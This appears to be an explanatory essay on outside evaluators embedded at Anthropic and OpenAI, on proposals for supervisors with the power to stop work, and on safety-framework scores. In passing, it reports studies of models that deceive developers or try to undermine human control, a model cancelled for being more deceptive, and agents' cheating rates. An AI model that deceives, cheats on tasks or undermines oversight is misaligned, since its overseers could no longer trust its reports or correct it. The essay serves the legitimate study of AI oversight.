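Embedded assessors are members of outside organisations who work inside an AI company with access to its models, staff or records. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had admitted a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what assessors could publish. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

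OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. The agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the most detailed public terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe these terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
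| Team | Six people, under a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
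| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
| Redaction | Only within narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes over redaction | METR can object publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions |
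| Power to stop | None publicly known | None publicly known |

OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had proposed a broader survey and asked to analyse internal incidents, using the Hugging Face attack as its example. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which the research group will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

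Mowshowitz welcomes these projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Amodei's essay gave evaluators the checking of such commitments as their first task. At Anthropic, METR may publish its findings on the company's practices.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four teams seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

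Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say in whether Apollo can publish evidence that may not appear in documents.

Employees may also say less to an assessor because OpenAI had recently dismissed, rightly or wrongly, three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. All three consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

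#### Pay and independence

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic also uses a paid evaluator, Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire.

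An unpaid assessor can still depend on a company. METR would lose no fee if it fell out with Anthropic, but it could lose the access its work requires. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR for such conflicts. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because few people know enough to evaluate these models, and many of them have worked with one another.

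The number of assessors also limits what they can check. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell preferred the arrangement to none, but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

### What happened when METR disagreed

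On November 5, METR published two reviews of Anthropic from an earlier project, separate from the embedded team. The reviews show what an outside assessor can achieve by disagreeing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

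METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining the acceleration would help competitors go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason to keep some details secret, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage.

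For those reviews, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The embedded team's terms only allow redactions in categories fixed in advance. The effect of this limit won't be clear until the team publishes its first report.

The more important disagreement concerned a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety rules for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish responded that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy. METR could make the disagreement public and prompt a reply, but Anthropic still decided whether its models had crossed the threshold.

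Part of the problem is scientific. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Assessors therefore have to rely on judgement, which outsiders can evaluate only if they can see the evidence.

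### A record, a supervisor and two clocks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply in *Who Can Say No?* that his plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. The bank does not control its supervisor's pay, the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and the strongest orders can freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures for AI companies.

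**The company would name a person for each important decision.** Before acting, it would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would later add what happened. The public would see a summary, but the supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely. The record would also show who overrode any warning. If OpenAI had kept such a record in June 2026, it would show who advised that stopping the company's cybersecurity evaluation "was not required".

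An independent supervisory team inside the company would have the power to stop releases, large training runs and agents. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Those limits would have to be short. Fernhill, the invented company, had only two weeks between finding a fault and launching its model.

Fernhill would publish how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. These times are meant to show when the company starts its next model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. Checking need not be faster than building. If Fernhill starts its next training run two weeks into a six-week review, it trains for four weeks without knowing what the reviewers will find. Fernhill would also have to publish, in advance, which checks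 it must finish before taking the next step.

A company could publish its decision records and times without waiting for its competitors. Giving an outsider the power to stop would require a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that lasting supervision will eventually require a law. They compare this to American banking, where the New York clearing house examined and sometimes expelled its member banks before the government took over supervision.

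### Who pays the supervisor and who removes one

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing any supervisor's independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". Under their plan, all the participating companies would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, and investors could also contribute. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the body's money, so it would need at least five. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI could fund it together, but if two of them left, the body would need money from investors.

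The proposal is less complete on dismissal. The supervisor with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Members of the independent body would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. But Rosenbacke and colleagues leave whom the supervisor would answer to for a future contract. Someone would need to be able to remove a supervisor who was incompetent or unfair.

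The independent body's two roles are also mismatched. Its draft terms describe a small panel that judges companies' published answers about who holds control, and does not evaluate models. Elsewhere, the proposal sends unresolved safety concerns to this body and gives it alone the power to extend an emergency stop. To decide whether a dangerous training run should stay paused, the members would need to understand the model or employ people who do.

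A laboratory facing an order to halt years of work might also withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work abroad, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. They want investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business with laboratories. Cloud providers would have conflicts of interest as enforcers, since Microsoft and Google build competing models and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A company could make withdrawal harder by writing the supervisor's powers into its charter, which Delaware law may allow, but a controlling shareholder could still help to change the charter.

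The first company to accept a binding stop would be at a disadvantage to its competitors. The proposal therefore delays the power to stop until an agreed number of companies have signed. This makes signing less risky, but it also lets every company support the plan while waiting for the others to sign.

Supervisors could interrupt safe work if their threshold for stopping is too low, or let danger through if it is too high. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow quick appeals, limit the length of emergency stops, and require supervisors to record decisions not to act. The last rule responds to the 2023 failure of the bank Credit Suisse. Switzerland's regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its regulatory powers, but never the strongest.

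The proposal is based on analogies rather than trials. Its appendix lists fifty older checks, from football referees to the separate testing of NASA's software, and describes them as illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Publishing decision records would take little effort and would start to show whether they do. The case for a binding power to stop depends more on finding competent supervisors whom the companies cannot control.

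### Auditors inside the company

As an alternative, Jonas Schuett proposes starting with internal auditors who report directly to the board and check both the managers taking the risks and the team that challenges those managers.

In June 2026, an internal auditor could have asked why OpenAI's monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluation and who could approve continuing it. Internal auditors can see trade secrets without negotiating over what can be published, and they stay longer than a four-month pilot. But they work for the company, their findings usually remain private, and they need directors who are willing to act. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit might not be enough, but considered it an obvious first step.

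Several companies have parts of this arrangement. Microsoft has a separate Office of Responsible AI, Anthropic has an executive responsible for its safety policy, and OpenAI has a board safety committee. But none of the six companies has publicly shown that its internal auditors test decisions about model safety and report the results directly to the board.

OpenAI could combine the two approaches fairly easily by having its embedded assessors report directly to its safety committee. The committee has the authority to halt a release but few known staff. Direct reporting would bring it serious findings from assessors who have time and expertise but no power to stop anything themselves. OpenAI is not publicly known to have set up this arrangement.

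### What the framework scores measure

Stelling and colleagues published their framework scores in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover governance and how companies find, analyse and reduce risks. The researchers gave each company a score out of 100% for each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, 8%.

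The median governance score was 20%, but a company that combined the best practices found across the twelve companies would have scored 75%. This was the widest gap among the four areas. One explanation is that companies can borrow governance practices, such as appointing an independent risk officer, from older industries, while methods for measuring AI risk are still developing.

Companies' scores on individual criteria were sometimes out of line with their overall rank. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated risk executive, while Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 and Cohere each scored 25%. The median was 0%, so Cohere scored above it despite ranking last overall.

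The scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, not its quality, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Two months after the scores appeared, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, and OpenAI later published a second framework, so the ratings are partly based on rules that no longer apply.

### Cheating rates and the shortage of companies

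A better rating would be useful if it predicted how models behave, such as how often they cheat on tasks. In December 2026, for example, the security company Gray Swan gave rates for AI agents ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Each figure describes a single model, and another model from the same company might behave quite differently. The difference between the figures could be due more to the models' size, training or purpose than to OpenAI's safety committee.

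With so few companies, even a perfect match between governance and behaviour would be weak evidence. If a researcher ranks four companies by how often one model from each cheats, there are 24 possible orders, so a governance ranking unrelated to cheating would match that order exactly 1 time in 24, or about 4% of the time. If the researcher tried 65 unrelated criteria, each ranking the companies without ties, about three would match by luck. The real criteria overlap, but the danger of finding a false pattern is the same.

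The companies also differ in money, staff, training methods and customers. Even twelve companies would be too few for a researcher to separate the effects of all these differences, and there are only four. Failures may also shape oversight, since a company often strengthens its oversight after an embarrassing failure, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

Release decisions further complicate the comparison. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, and later released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the 0.8% rate. The cancellation may have been good governance that improved the company's result, but nobody outside OpenAI knows who made the decision. Records of such decisions could show whether a safety objection changed a model before release. Researchers could also compare a company's records from before and after it changed a reporting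 line.
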